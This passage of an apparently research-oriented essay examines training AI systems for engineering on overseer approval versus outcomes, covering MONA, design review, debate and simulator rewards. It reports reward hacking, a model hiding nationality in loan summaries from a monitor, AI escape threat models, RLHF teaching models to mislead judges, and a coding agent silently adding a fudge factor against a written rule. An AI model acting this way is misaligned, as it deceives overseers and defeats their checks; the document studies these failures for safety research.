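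With ordinary training, the model scored above the 0.4 limit while the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to describe the same finances more warmly for Welsh applicants, whom it should accept, than for English ones, whom it should reject. When the researchers switched the nationality on an application and changed nothing else, the model's performance collapsed. The model trained with MONA scored close to the limit, and switching the nationality made no difference.

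The monitor may not have caused the hiding. In one run the researchers accidentally made it reward mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model still hid nationality. They suspect that Gemini's earlier training had made it reluctant to mention nationality. This hardly matters for the comparison with MONA, because the code was useful only if the reward for the decision could influence the summary.

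The camera task does not use a language model. A program moves around a four-by-four grid and earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole, minus 0.01 for each step it takes. A camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in, so the program is meant to score for only one box. However, the program can block the camera's view with one box, then push both boxes into the hole.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), by an independent researcher, gives figures for this task. In the data that the DeepMind team released, a neural network trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases, and did what its designers intended in 7.7%. With MONA and a perfect overseer, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. Heath checked the published results but did not repeat the full training. In another test by the DeepMind team, MONA removed the trick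 from a network that had started out using it every time, so the method does more than keep a network from discovering the trick.

These experiments are good evidence for the mechanism, but little evidence of how often it would matter in engineering. The researchers designed the tasks so that a hack was available and easy to see, and the two tasks that use language models have only two steps each. The researchers also tried a series of auctions in which two models could profit by taking turns to win at low prices. Models given ordinary training never settled on that scheme, so MONA had nothing to prevent. An engineering project has far more steps than any of these tasks, and its overseer must forecast much more.

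### Where the approval comes from

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer produces the approval. Farquhar and colleagues showed this by replacing the overseer in the loan task with a score based on success. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made a decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The hidden code came back because the trained model learned to write summaries whose tone pushed the frozen copy towards the right answer.

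Scoring a step by how often it leads to success therefore has a safety problem as well as a cost problem, because it rewards the step for any effect it has on the result, including effects no overseer would approve of. The DeepMind team ruled out several existing methods of this type for MONA, including the one in *Math-Shepherd* (2024), which grades mathematical steps without human labels.

The team also listed six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. Applied to the magnet, they look like this:

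| How the overseer grades the 12-tesla proposal | What the grade depends on |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the proposal would help if the overseer finished the design | The overseer's own plan |
| Predicts whether it would help if the AI system finished the design | The overseer's understanding of the proposal |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market or a research team | The forecaster's understanding and honesty |
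| Finishes the design personally and scores it in a simulator or a real test | A result that the system can influence by nudging the overseer |
| Lets the AI system finish the design and scores it in a simulator | A simulated result |
| Lets the AI system finish the design and builds it | A physical result, as in ordinary reinforcement learning |

The better forecaster ranks below the ordinary overseer because it may predict rewards from tricks the overseer would miss. For example, traders in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward, without mentioning that nobody wanted the reward earned that way. The overseer would then unknowingly approve the trick.

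Nobody has tested the whole ranking. Heath made a start by replacing the perfect overseer in the camera task with simple statistical models trained on examples to predict good and bad behaviour. Heath recorded no cases of the best version blocking the camera and scoring twice, but that version did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath ran most configurations only once. As Heath points out, a program that usually fails at everything has few chances to cheat, so the lack of recorded cheating is weak evidence of safety. Heath adds that longer training might make the program better at the task or bring the cheating back.

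### The argument for safety

The argument that approval makes training safer can be set out in five steps:

1. Training strengthens whatever thinking leads to high grades.
2. When grades depend on later results, training can strengthen schemes that unfold over several steps, including schemes that no overseer recognises.
3. If overseers grade each proposal before anyone carries it out, and each update changes only the thinking behind that proposal, the later results of a scheme cannot strengthen it.
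4. A single step is easier to judge than a long course of action, and a bad one usually does less harm.
5. Training therefore gives the system no reason to set up schemes that overseers do not foresee, and the hacks it still rewards are easier to deal with.

The third step is true almost by definition within one project, but it is less certain over many projects because engineers learn from results. If a rigged test makes a weak coil look good, overseers may trust similar coils more and grade them higher next time. The test results would then influence training through the overseers' opinions. This feedback is slower and less precise than ordinary reinforcement learning, but a company would not want to stop its engineers from learning what works.

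The fourth step is an assumption, as Farquhar, Lindner and Shah make clear in *MONA*, a blog post about the paper. Whether it holds depends on how large each of the AI's steps is. In the programming task, some models found a one-step hack, a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. A magnet design that suits only the conditions of a known bench test would be similar. Farquhar and colleagues recommend choosing steps too small to do unacceptable harm on their own. A proposal to order a complete magnet may be too large a step, since the order can contain hundreds of decisions.

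The conclusion is about what training encourages, and Farquhar, Lindner and Shah do not guarantee that a system will avoid long schemes. Each step toward a harmful result might look best to the overseer, or the system might pursue a goal it picked up in some other way.

### The hidden process behind each step

Byrnes initially thought the name "process-based supervision" was almost a trick. Each step in a system's printed plan for cheaper car sensors is the outcome of thinking that nobody has seen, although the plan may look like a process because its steps are understandable and follow one another. While doing that thinking, the system might work out how to escape and then print whatever would help. Byrnes called the method's apparent transparency "a hope" and thought a plan was needed.

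The magnet's pressure calculation could likewise be the real reason for the proposal, or the system could have chosen the design for some other reason and added a calculation that reviewers would like. Labeling the step correct doesn't distinguish these cases, because the calculation is right in both. Ought's method is less exposed to this problem if the tasks are small enough, because a model that can only look up the strength of steel has little room to plan anything else. Byrnes accepted that limiting a system's thinking might remove the danger, but doubted that such a system could do much useful work.

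The objection is weaker against Karnofsky's scheme because it does not require anyone to see the thinking. After an exchange with Karnofsky, Byrnes concluded that the scheme works by controlling which behaviour training can reward. To judge it, he divided the danger into two problems at opposite ends of a spectrum.

The easier problem begins when training rewards a small misdeed. Suppose the system exaggerates a future order in an email to a steel supplier to get faster delivery. The project goes better, nobody notices the lie, and training on the result makes similar lies more likely. Over time the system could become bolder and more skilful at gaining money or influence. Under Karnofsky's scheme, an auditor grades the email before anyone sends it, and the supplier's response never affects training. The lie can therefore earn a higher grade only by appealing to the auditor. Byrnes agreed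 that this solves the easier problem.

It also leaves the system with a reason to make its proposals look better than they are. Byrnes expected its explanations to become more elaborate and eventually to include falsehoods that auditors could not check. Karnofsky argued that this habit is not the kind that leads an AI system to escape human control, and Byrnes was inclined to agree. But a persuasive, false strength calculation is still a serious failure for someone who has to stand near the magnet.

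### Goals that generalise badly

The harder problem is a system that never misbehaves in training and then suddenly makes a bid for power. Karnofsky's scheme is not meant to solve this, and Byrnes thought it would not help much. Such a system may have learned a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended goal in other situations, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

Byrnes explained how a system could come to care about the future even when every grade comes from an audit. A system that thinks for hours before each proposal earns better grades if it plans well, invents new strategies, notices its own confusion and predicts what its auditors will think. Auditors prefer proposals that they expect to turn out well, so to predict their judgments, the system has to form its own expectations about the future. It may therefore come to care about the future itself. In training,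 this would usually help it earn good grades, so training would strengthen the concern.

If such a system gave up reward on its current step to gain something later, training would discourage that. But the correction would come too late if the system waited for a situation unlike any in training and succeeded at its first attempt. MONA's mathematics does not rule this out, because it describes the incentives that training creates, and a system can have a goal that never conflicted with those incentives.

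Karnofsky replied that this is a real possibility but "noticeably less likely" than trouble from directly rewarding unintended outcomes, provided that developers use process-based supervision. He gave significant weight to the possibility that misgeneralised goals never become dangerous. He also suggested that misleading substitutes for the intended goal might do less damage when an AI is graded on approval rather than results. Byrnes thought this possible, but described it as a claim that outcome-based supervision is even worse.

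Much of the disagreement is about how future systems will acquire their abilities. Byrnes shared some of Karnofsky's optimism about a system that learns almost entirely by imitating human writing, with a tiny amount of reinforcement learning at the end. Such a system would probably plan in human ways, and people rarely plan to overthrow humanity. But Byrnes doubted that this method could produce the most powerful systems, which he expected to rely much more on reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues noted in 2025 that developers were increasingly training language models with reinforcement learning over many steps. This trend makes imitation less reassuring than it was in 2023, though it does not show that the resulting systems have dangerous goals.

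### What approval costs an engineering project

Approval can also make a system less useful. Byrnes compared a system under Karnofsky's scheme to an employee who, before sending each email, believes the world is about to end and the boss will then judge the email. Such an employee would care about results only as far as the boss could foresee them.

In one of Byrnes's examples, an AI system designing an aeroplane proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. This might be the right question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the whole design would struggle to tell it from a thousand similar questions that lead nowhere. To grade the proposal well, the auditor might have to repeat much of the project.

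Steps that gather information are especially hard to grade. In another example, a system proposes spending \$225 on a laser safety standard because it is unsure of a rule. The auditor can judge whether a person would be unsure, but not whether the system already knows the answer. Decisions about physical trials are hard to grade for the same reason, since the best prototype to build next is often the one that would settle the designer's doubts. A company with twenty prototypes would want its AI system to choose them well.

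Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA probably could not have produced Move 37, a move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. But they prove that the method can do better than copying people. If the approval correctly measures how well an expert would do after each action, a policy that maximises immediate reward plus approval does at least as well as the expert. If the approval instead measures how well the best possible policy would do, MONA finds an equally good policy.

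These proofs assume that the overseer is accurate, but in Byrnes's examples the overseer lacks the information to be accurate. Byrnes feared that process supervision might limit a powerful system so much that it could achieve nothing significant, but also expected that there might be good counterarguments. The experiments cannot settle this, because an overseer has far less to know about a loan application than about an aeroplane. In January 2025, the DeepMind team advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time, because the team thought people could probably still find and correct those systems' hacks.

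### Why engineers trusted the James Webb telescope

Nobody could test the complete James Webb Space Telescope in its final orbit before launch, so engineers had to reason about how its parts would work together there. The claim that they trusted the telescope because of its plan and its well-understood parts is therefore partly right, and it makes approval look more promising for machines.

However, they knew a great deal about those parts from physical trials. In 2017, NASA tested the mirrors and instruments for about three months in a giant vacuum chamber in Houston, at temperatures close to those in space. Engineers also practised unfolding the full-size sunshield on the ground. In 2018, after a test that exposed the spacecraft to launch noise, they found that screws and washers had come off the sunshield's cover, a fault that a good plan and careful reviews had not prevented.

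The telescope is therefore an example of engineers using a plan to connect the results of many smaller trials. A company designing a fusion magnet could work similarly, testing samples of superconductor, single coils and joints, then asking experts whether the complete design follows from the results. With MONA, the measurements could serve as immediate rewards and the experts' forecasts as approval. This would use up fewer complete generators, but it would still need a supply of physical trials.

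The comparison with AI training is also limited because the telescope's engineers wanted it to work and could tell reviewers about their doubts. An AI system trained on approval learns to write plans that reviewers like, and has no incentive to mention doubts that would lower its grade. The same plan is therefore weaker evidence when it comes from such a system.

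## Expert design review as supervision by human judges

Engineers have a formal procedure for judging machines before anyone builds them, called design review. A group of experts reads the plans, questions the designers and advises on whether the project should go ahead. NASA's systems engineering rules, *NPR 7123.1D*, set out this procedure in detail, and developers who wanted to train an AI system on expert approval could start by copying it.

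### What a project has to show

A NASA project goes through a series of reviews between the first idea and the launch, three of which deal most directly with the design.

| Review | What the project submits | Part of what passing requires |
|---|---|---|
| System requirements review | The requirements, a preliminary way to verify each one, and a preliminary safety analysis | The requirements meet the customers' needs and the project can probably achieve them |
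| Preliminary design review | An outline design, the comparisons behind it, and a list of potential single-point failures | The design should meet the requirements at an acceptable risk, and any new technology is ready or has a backup |
| Critical design review | The detailed design, the specifications for building it, and the reasons for accepting each single-point failure | The design should meet the requirements with adequate margins, and the plans for testing are complete |

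A single-point failure is a part whose failure alone could cause the loss of the mission, the hardware or the crew. For the magnet in the earlier example, reviewers would first ask whether the generator needs a field of 12 tesla. In the second review, they would ask whether a steel case of that kind could hold the coil. By the third, they would expect drawings, a calculated safety margin and test results for the steel.

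The critical design review has 20 success criteria. One requires completed tests of material properties, and another requires that engineers have developed and tested trial units, simulations or both according to plan. The reviewers' approval therefore depends partly on physical trials, even though nobody has built the complete machine.

Reviewers write their objections on comment forms. Before the next review, the project must respond to every form or have a plan for dealing with those still open. A design can also go forward without meeting a requirement if the project has a waiver.

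### Who sits on the board

For large projects, the judges form a standing review board. NASA's *Standing Review Board Handbook* (2023) says members must come from outside the project's chain of command and have no serious conflict of interest. The same core members normally stay with a project until it is ready to operate, so they get to know its history. The board only gives advice, and a senior official decides whether the project moves to its next phase.

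Most of what the board knows comes from the project. It can see existing data on costs, schedules and risks 100 days before the main review meeting, and it receives formal deliveries 60 and 20 days before. At the meeting, the project's leaders present their work and answer questions. Members may also attend reviews of individual subsystems, and under the handbook they should look for improvements beyond the plans presented.

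The board then rates the project green, yellow or red on six broad criteria, including the technical approach. Green means an acceptable design with adequate margins. Yellow might mean that the design is still changing when it should have settled, and red might mean that its margins are clearly too small. The standard rises as the project matures, so the board may rate a weakness yellow at an early review and red at a later one.

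### From verdicts to training grades

Converting these ratings into a reward takes little work. A developer could count green as 1, yellow as 0.5 and red as 0, then apply the scale to the 20 criteria of the critical design review. Averaging the scores could hide a fatal fault, just as adding up step scores can. Using the lowest score instead would give 0 to any design with a red:

$$R = \min(v_1, v_2, \dots, v_{20})$$

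Here $v_k$ is the score on criterion $k$. A weak designer gets little guidance from this formula, because a design with ten reds scores 0 and so does an improved version with nine.

Written comments contain more information than colour ratings. A comment such as "The case has no margin at the lower joint" identifies a particular decision, which helps with credit assignment. But a developer who penalised the system for each comment would also reward it for leaving out anything that prompts comments, such as an odd test result.

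Full reviews are also expensive. Suppose a board has 15 members who each spend a 40-hour week on a design, at the earlier rate of \$100 an hour. Each verdict would cost \$60,000, and 100,000 verdicts would cost \$6 billion. Paying an engineer to read every design for an hour would cost \$10 million, which would cover about 167 full reviews. Full reviews would therefore be scarce, as physical trials are, and developers training on approval would have to accept quicker human judgements or train an AI judge to imitate the board.

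A human design team faces a handful of reviews per project, while an AI system in training might face thousands and learn from every verdict. NASA's independence rules guard against reviewers who want the project to pass, but they offer little protection against a system that has learned the reviewers' habits. Keeping the same members on a board helps it understand a project, but would also make their habits easier for the system to learn.

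### How many faults reviewers catch

The best-known measurements of review come from software. Michael Fagan of IBM described a formal method in *Design and Code Inspections to Reduce Errors in Program Development* (1976). A small team meets to look for errors in a design or program, and the author fixes them afterwards. In one of Fagan's examples, inspections found 82% of all the errors eventually discovered. The true rate may have been lower, because the calculation leaves out errors that nobody ever found.

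Barry Boehm and Victor Basili later reported in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001) that reviews catch between 31% and 93% of defects, with a median of about 60%. Three successive reviews that each caught 60% of the remaining faults would miss 6.4% of the original faults, but only if each had a fresh chance of noticing what the others missed. Reviewers who read the same documents and share the same assumptions will do worse. Rates may also differ for machines, because a program's text contains everything the computer will execute, while a drawing leaves out much of what will happen to the metal.

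A detection rate also depends on who wrote the design. Imagine 1,000 designs, of which 100 have a serious fault, and reviewers who notice 60 of those faults. A developer then trains the designing system on the reviewers' verdicts. In one case it learns to correct the faults they notice, and in the other it learns to disguise them:

| | Before training | After learning to correct | After learning to disguise |
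|---|---|---|---|
| Faults reviewers notice | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Faults reviewers miss | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Designs approved | 940 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of approved designs with a fault | 4.3% | 4.0% | 10% |

The reviewers approve every design in both cases, so the developer cannot tell from their verdicts whether the AI corrected its faults or disguised them. Which is more likely depends on which is easier. For example, a wrong unit is easy to correct, but an optimistic assumption about how steel ages may be easier to hide in an appendix than to fix.

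### What the reviewers of the 737 MAX were told

The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how review can fail when the designers don't pass on an important change. The aircraft had a flight-control program called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. In the early design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees, and it acted only when signals showed both a steep angle to the airflow and a high g-force.

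In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds. It raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition, so a false reading from one angle sensor was enough to activate the program. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not given the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training did not. False readings later activated MCAS on two airliners, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

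Some of the engineers who could have objected were judging an outdated description of the machine. More time or skill would have helped them only if they had used it to discover the change. A board that grades an AI system's designs would depend on the system's own account in the same way. Developers can reduce this dependence by giving reviewers the design files, the complete record of changes and the raw test data, but someone still has to notice which of several thousand changes matters.

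### Training on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested how training a language model on human approval affects the people who judge its answers. The researchers used a standard version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models on what people prefer, and did not try to make the models deceptive. People then had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct, and the researchers compared these decisions with known answers.

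The models became better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on QuALITY, a set of difficult reading questions, and by 18.3% on APPS, a set of programming problems. This resembles the last column of the table above, where approval rises but the designs do not improve. Probing, which checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception, works on models deliberately trained to mislead but did not carry over to these models.

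The judges worked quickly, and a NASA board with weeks to prepare would probably be harder to fool. But careful boards are too expensive for routine training. The hypothetical budget in the earlier price comparison gave an engineer five minutes per step, which is within this experiment's range. Each extra hour per judgement makes the grades more reliable but reduces how many the developer can get.

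The experiment used 2024 models and ordinary questions, so its percentages are weak evidence of how often an expert would approve a bad magnet. But it shows that a standard training method can make errors harder to detect without any developer intending it.

### A physicist reviews an AI's code

A more recent case is more like engineering. Nguyen (2026), in *Physics Is All You Need?*, describes supervising Claude Code, an AI coding agent, as it wrote about 2,100 lines of software to predict how galaxies cluster. The work took 12 days and 57 sessions. An established program for the same calculation provided reference answers, so the agent could test every function as it went.

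Nguyen recorded 15 problems. The agent solved ten alone, mostly mistakes in conventions, transcription or coefficients that showed up clearly in the tests. Nguyen helped it solve two more faster by noticing numbers of the wrong size. The other three needed a physicist's judgement.

The longest of these took 33 sessions. The agent had built its code on the assumption that a certain blurring effect is the same in every direction, when it depends on the angle to the line of sight. No choice of coefficients could fix that, so each adjustment improved one result and worsened another, and errors stayed between 8% and 86%. Nguyen asked the agent, without mentioning any physics, to consider whether its whole approach might be wrong. The agent defended its design and continued as before. When Nguyen supplied the missing idea, the agent rebuilt the code in one session and the errors fell to between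 1% and 2%.

This is awkward for step-by-step approval. The agent's work within those sessions was coherent and methodical, so a judge who graded each change separately might have approved most of them. Nguyen suggests calling in a person after roughly five to ten sessions without steady progress, which means judging the course of the project as well as its latest step.

In another case, the agent multiplied one term by an adjustable number and searched for the value that gave the smallest errors. The code passed every test at 0.27. The project had a written rule against such "fudge factors", but the agent treated the number as a free parameter in an existing formula and did not report it. Nguyen asked what 0.27 corresponded to in the theory, and the agent confirmed that it corresponded to nothing. Setting the number to zero exposed the underlying fault, and three lines of code with the correct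 formula fixed it. The episode lasted about 50 minutes.

Like a gamed design, the coefficient in the code fitted the test conditions but would have given wrong predictions for a universe with different properties. An expert caught it by asking why the code worked, and good design reviewers should ask the same kind of question.

The study covers a single project, which Nguyen both supervised and wrote up. Nguyen acknowledges a selection bias, because the physicist stepped in when the agent was stuck. The record therefore contains no cases in which the physicist's advice was wrong or slower than leaving the agent alone. The development log did not record who proposed each fix, so the division of credit relies partly on memory. The agent was not being trained during the project, so Nguyen's verdicts did not change its parameters and it had no opportunity to learn what would get past this reviewer.

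### Lending judges a critic and an opponent

Even an attentive and independent expert may know too little to grade an AI system's proposals. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes uses the examples of the bolt supplier, the laser standard and Move 37 to illustrate three problems with relying on such a judge. Judges lack the project's context, cannot tell whether a proposed test would resolve a real uncertainty, and reject good ideas they cannot follow. Researchers have proposed two main ways for AI to help human judges. In critique, an AI system points out faults in the work. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and the judge picks a winner, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

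There is reasonable evidence that AI critics help people find faults in software. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code that other models had written. On naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to those of human contractors 63% of the time. The model also reported faults that weren't there. Contractors working with it caught about as many bugs as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms.

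#### Missing context

For the bolt-supplier email, a critic that has read the entire design record could tell the auditor which calculation depends on the tempering temperature and how much the answer might change the result. An opponent in a debate could propose a more useful question. Khan and colleagues tested debate with a similar information gap in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions from QuALITY. Only the debaters could read the story behind each question. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88%, and that of weaker language models acting as judges from 48% to 76%.

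The judges also did better when the debaters were more persuasive. This doesn't necessarily contradict the RLHF result on the same set of questions, because here every persuasive debater faced an opponent. The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive by selecting and revising their arguments, without sustained training that could have taught them a judge's weaknesses.

A program in this experiment marked which quotations really came from the story, which gave the judges some facts to rely on. Judges of an engineering debate have similar help when the dispute is about the contents of a test report. They have less when one side claims that a new alloy will crack after ten years and no record covers the alloy. Kenton et al.'s *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024) found a similar limit. Debate beat having the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text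 that the judge lacked, but results were mixed on tasks without such a gap. On this evidence, debate should help most with the part of Byrnes's first cost that comes from not having read the files.

#### Doubts that may not be real

The second problem is harder to remove. The auditor can't tell whether the doubt behind the laser-standard purchase is real, so auditors can reward only tests that look informative to them. Byrnes points out that an auditor with more time or different experience may in turn know something the system doesn't.

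Debate gives an opponent a reason to expose a false doubt. If the rule is already in the project's files, the opponent can quote it and win. For a physical trial, a critic could also forecast the result. A company with twenty prototypes would want to know in advance if a trial was almost certain to succeed, because the company would learn very little from running it.

This depends on whether the critic can find or reconstruct the information the designing system has. A vague expectation built up over months of design work may not appear in any file. The two systems could also make the same mistaken forecast, especially if they are copies of one model. The experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues measured whether judges chose correct answers, so they are only indirect evidence about choosing informative tests.

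#### Good ideas that look wrong

In the third case, the system has a good idea that its judge cannot understand, as with AlphaGo's Move 37. Byrnes expects thorough, AI-assisted audits to reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

Critics have been shown to find bugs, which helps a judge reject faulty designs but does little to help the judge approve a sound design that looks unfamiliar. A judge who distrusts a new kind of magnet may become even less willing to approve it after reading a list of possible problems. Debate is more promising because it also rewards a defender for breaking a strange idea into claims the judge can check. The judge might accept an unusual coil shape once the defender has shown separately that it lowers the peak stress, that a factory can wind it and that the field stays uniform.

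Some good ideas may not break down so neatly. If the only convincing argument for a design is that it works, the judge needs results from a simulation or a physical trial before approving it. Byrnes also thinks the three drawbacks might be absent, or even advantages, for the systems of 2023, because those systems were not very good at working things out for themselves. The drawbacks should grow as systems come to know more than their human judges.

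### Questions that nobody asks

All these aids depend on somebody raising the right issue. Wentworth's home generator, which works as promised but is easy to turn into a bomb, would pass every stage of a review that asked only about cost, simplicity and power. Reviewers would approve the customer's wishes at the system requirements review, confirm that the outline met them at the preliminary design review, and find adequate margins at the critical design review. *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* specifies that the AI system would have revealed the danger if its user had asked, so the failure does not involve deception.

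Wentworth compares this to an aircraft with identical levers side by side for the flaps and landing gear. Pilots kept pulling the wrong one until engineers put a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever. If developers build the right question into the AI system, they have to think of it only once, and safety no longer depends on every user remembering to ask it each time.

One reader of the post objected that people have been learning from accidents for centuries and becoming more careful, so it may be fine to rely on human judgement for some aspects of safety until AI systems can do more of the work. Another said that the story is about dangerous technology becoming widely available, which could happen even with a perfectly aligned system. That classification seems right, but it doesn't change the problem for reviewers.

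In the 2022 thread about oversight, William_S proposed rewarding an AI critic with 1 if its criticism makes people unhappy about a plan and 0 otherwise. This would partly solve the problem, because the critic would have an incentive to mention the bomb even if no person had thought to look for one. But the critic would also be rewarded for making good plans sound terrible, so William_S suggested using debate or further rounds of evaluation to test its claims.

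Wentworth doubted that this kind of approach would be enough. He argued that people who oversee a more intelligent system often won't know which parts of its plans matter. Asking the system what to ask wouldn't solve this, because they would need the same knowledge to judge its answer. The disagreement is partly about what the critic already knows. The critic in the bomb story knows about the danger, so an open invitation to object should get it to speak up. Nguyen's agent did not see the problem with its approach. A general request to reconsider achieved nothing, and the agent changed course only after a physicist named the relevant effect.

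Design reviews use lists of questions from past projects so that reviewers are less likely to miss something. NASA's criteria cover counterfeit parts, cybersecurity and the disposal of the spacecraft, and the system requirements review checks whether the project has considered lessons from earlier projects. A list like this improves after each failure that is small enough to learn from. It would help less with the home generator, because the owner has already put the plans online and nobody can withdraw them.

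## Whether a simulator's score is outcome supervision in disguise

A persuasive explanation can influence a judge but can't change a score that a simulator computes from the design alone, so simulators appeal to developers who distrust judges' approval. However, a developer who replaces judges with a simulator may have gone back to grading results, except that the results are now computed instead of measured.

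### From design file to score

A simulator needs a design that a program can read. For a camera lens, this can be a table with a row for each glass surface, listing its curvature, material and distance to the next surface. In *OPTIAGENT*, Geng, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to write such tables from a short specification.

Their program grades each table in stages. It checks that it can read the table and then applies some basic rules, such as that there must be a gap between the last lens and the image. If the table passes, the program traces light rays through the lenses and compares the focal length with the one requested. A lens that comes close enough also earns a score for sharpness:

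$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{structure}} \times (R_{\text{rays}} + \delta\, R_{\text{sharpness}})$$

The first two terms are 0 or 1, so a design that fails either check scores 0. The switch $\delta$ is 1 if the focal length is within 5% of the target and the rays land within 0.1 millimetres of the right point, and 0 otherwise.

The order of the checks matters. When the researchers rewarded sharpness from the start, training broke down and the model produced no usable lenses. With the switch, 90.1% of its designs were usable, compared with 56.9% before training, and the average error in focal length fell from 42.1% to 1.0%. Adding a language model as a judge between the last two stages raised the share of usable designs to 93.7%, but the images were about three times as blurred after a final adjustment in commercial software. All these figures come from optical programs, not from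 manufactured lenses.

Simonds (2025), in *LLMs for Engineering*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to design amateur rockets, using a flight simulator called RocketPy. One task was to reach an altitude of 3,048 metres, and the score was a weighted sum:

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{altitude}} + 0.15\,R_{\text{cost}} + 0.15\,R_{\text{landing}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{drift}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{structure}}$$

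Under this formula, a rocket that broke up in flight would lose only 10 points out of 100 for the breakup. The prompt included the scoring code, so the model had access to this small penalty. If the structural check had multiplied the score, like the checks for lenses, the broken rocket would have scored zero.

The trained model's best score was 79.98, compared with 76.57 for a person with several years' experience of university rocket competitions. In a second task, landing near a distant target, the model scored 95.6 and the person 91.6. The person had ten attempts, while the model needed about 3,000 simulations to overtake them. RocketPy has predicted the peak altitude of real flights to within 2%, but people had designed those rockets and chosen to fly them.

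### Training on a neutron simulator

Neutron instruments direct a beam of neutrons at a sample to study its structure. Engineers design these instruments in simulation long before building them, so they are a natural test of model-based supervision. *NeutronGym* (Ding and Do, 2026) builds a training environment around McStas, the standard simulator for neutron instruments. McStas reads a text description of an instrument, simulates the paths of neutrons through the instrument and calculates what each detector would record.

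In their main task, the AI system designs a guide, a channel with reflecting walls that carries neutrons from the source to the sample. It chooses the widths of the entrance and exit and the quality of the reflective coating. The guide's beam has to match the width and angular spread of a beam from a hidden design, both to within 5%. The system gets ten turns, so it can try a design, look at the results and adjust.

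A proposal has to pass three checks before the physics counts. It must set only the permitted numbers and keep them within their limits, a short simulation must finish, and the full simulation must deliver at least 500 neutron detections. Each check is worth 0.25. A design that passes all three earns

$$R = 0.75 + 0.25\min(r, 2)$$

where $r$ is the permitted error divided by the design's worst error. A design that is 10% off has an $r$ of 0.5 and earns 0.875. At 5% off it earns 1, and at 2.5% or better it earns the maximum of 1.25.

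Ding and Do trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, which compares each attempt with others at the same task. The model's success rate on 300 new tasks rose from 11.3% to 76.7% in one run, and reached 69.0% in a second run from a different random starting point. The simulator graded about 14,000 designs in each run, which would take less than ten minutes at the 30 simulations a second that Ding and Do report for one processor core. Grading by simulation can therefore take little computing time when the physics is simple enough.

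Partial credit accounted for much of the difference. When only passing earned a reward, the success rate reached just 16.7%, because in most batches every attempt received the same reward, as twenty failed prototypes would. Partial credit largely solved this problem, though the comparison rests on one training run with each kind of reward. It was not enough by itself, since another run, on three kinds of task at once, failed on one of them even with partial credit.

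The trained model easily beat Qwen3-32B, an untrained model about four times its size. It did not beat the leading commercial models, which solved 98–99% of the first 100 tasks without special training. A conventional search program scored 81.0% when Ding and Do gave it the relevant optical formula as a starting point and 13.3% without it. The trained model had no such formula in its instructions, so it seems to have learned something equivalent from the scores. In a separate check, its success rate fell from 73.0% after 220 updates to 56.7% after 340, while the training reward kept rising.

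### Tests without a language model

Before trusting a high success rate, Ding and Do tried to get one without any AI. They tested each kind of task by submitting the same fixed design every time, by applying a simple rule to the numbers in the prompt, and by trying the solution to each task on all the others. They rejected a kind of task if copying numbers from the prompt worked, or if they could not rule out, at 95% confidence, that one fixed design solved more than 20% of cases.

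They judged four of their own task designs unfit for training:

| Task | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| Guide, first version | The target was so easy that untrained models passed 80–93% of the time |
| Guide, repaired version | A rule that copied two limits from the prompt passed 96.3% of the time |
| Small-angle scattering | A simple rule based on the prompt passed 56% of the time |
| Curved guide, first version | In about a quarter of cases, any sufficiently transparent design would do |

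The first version of the guide task predates the probes. The curved guide passed the probes because no single design solved many cases. Ding and Do found its fault only when they examined which designs were succeeding.

The repaired guide is the most instructive failure. Training raised the model's success rate from 18.0% to 98.7%, but the copying rule did almost as well. The simulator made no mistake and the guides met their targets, yet the score was a poor measure of whether the model had learned to design anything.

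The scattering task had also produced gamed designs. In these instruments, two pinholes narrow the beam before it reaches the sample, and a block called a beamstop absorbs the neutrons that pass straight through. The score counted all neutrons at the detector, so opening the pinholes as wide as possible raised it by letting the direct beam leak around the beamstop. Designs using this trick passed 8 of 25 tasks, one of them with 11,992 times the target. A conventional search had also found the trick, and 22 of the 35 best designs it had stored relied on it.

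### Whether engineering lacks checkable designs

All three systems depended on a design format that a program could check and run. *Engineering as Code* (Song, 2026) argues that most physical engineering has no such format, and that this holds AI back more than lack of ability does. In programming, mathematics and chip design, a structured description allows automatic checking, which provides the fast feedback that makes reinforcement learning work. Designs for buildings and machines are usually geometric models, which don't provide such a description.

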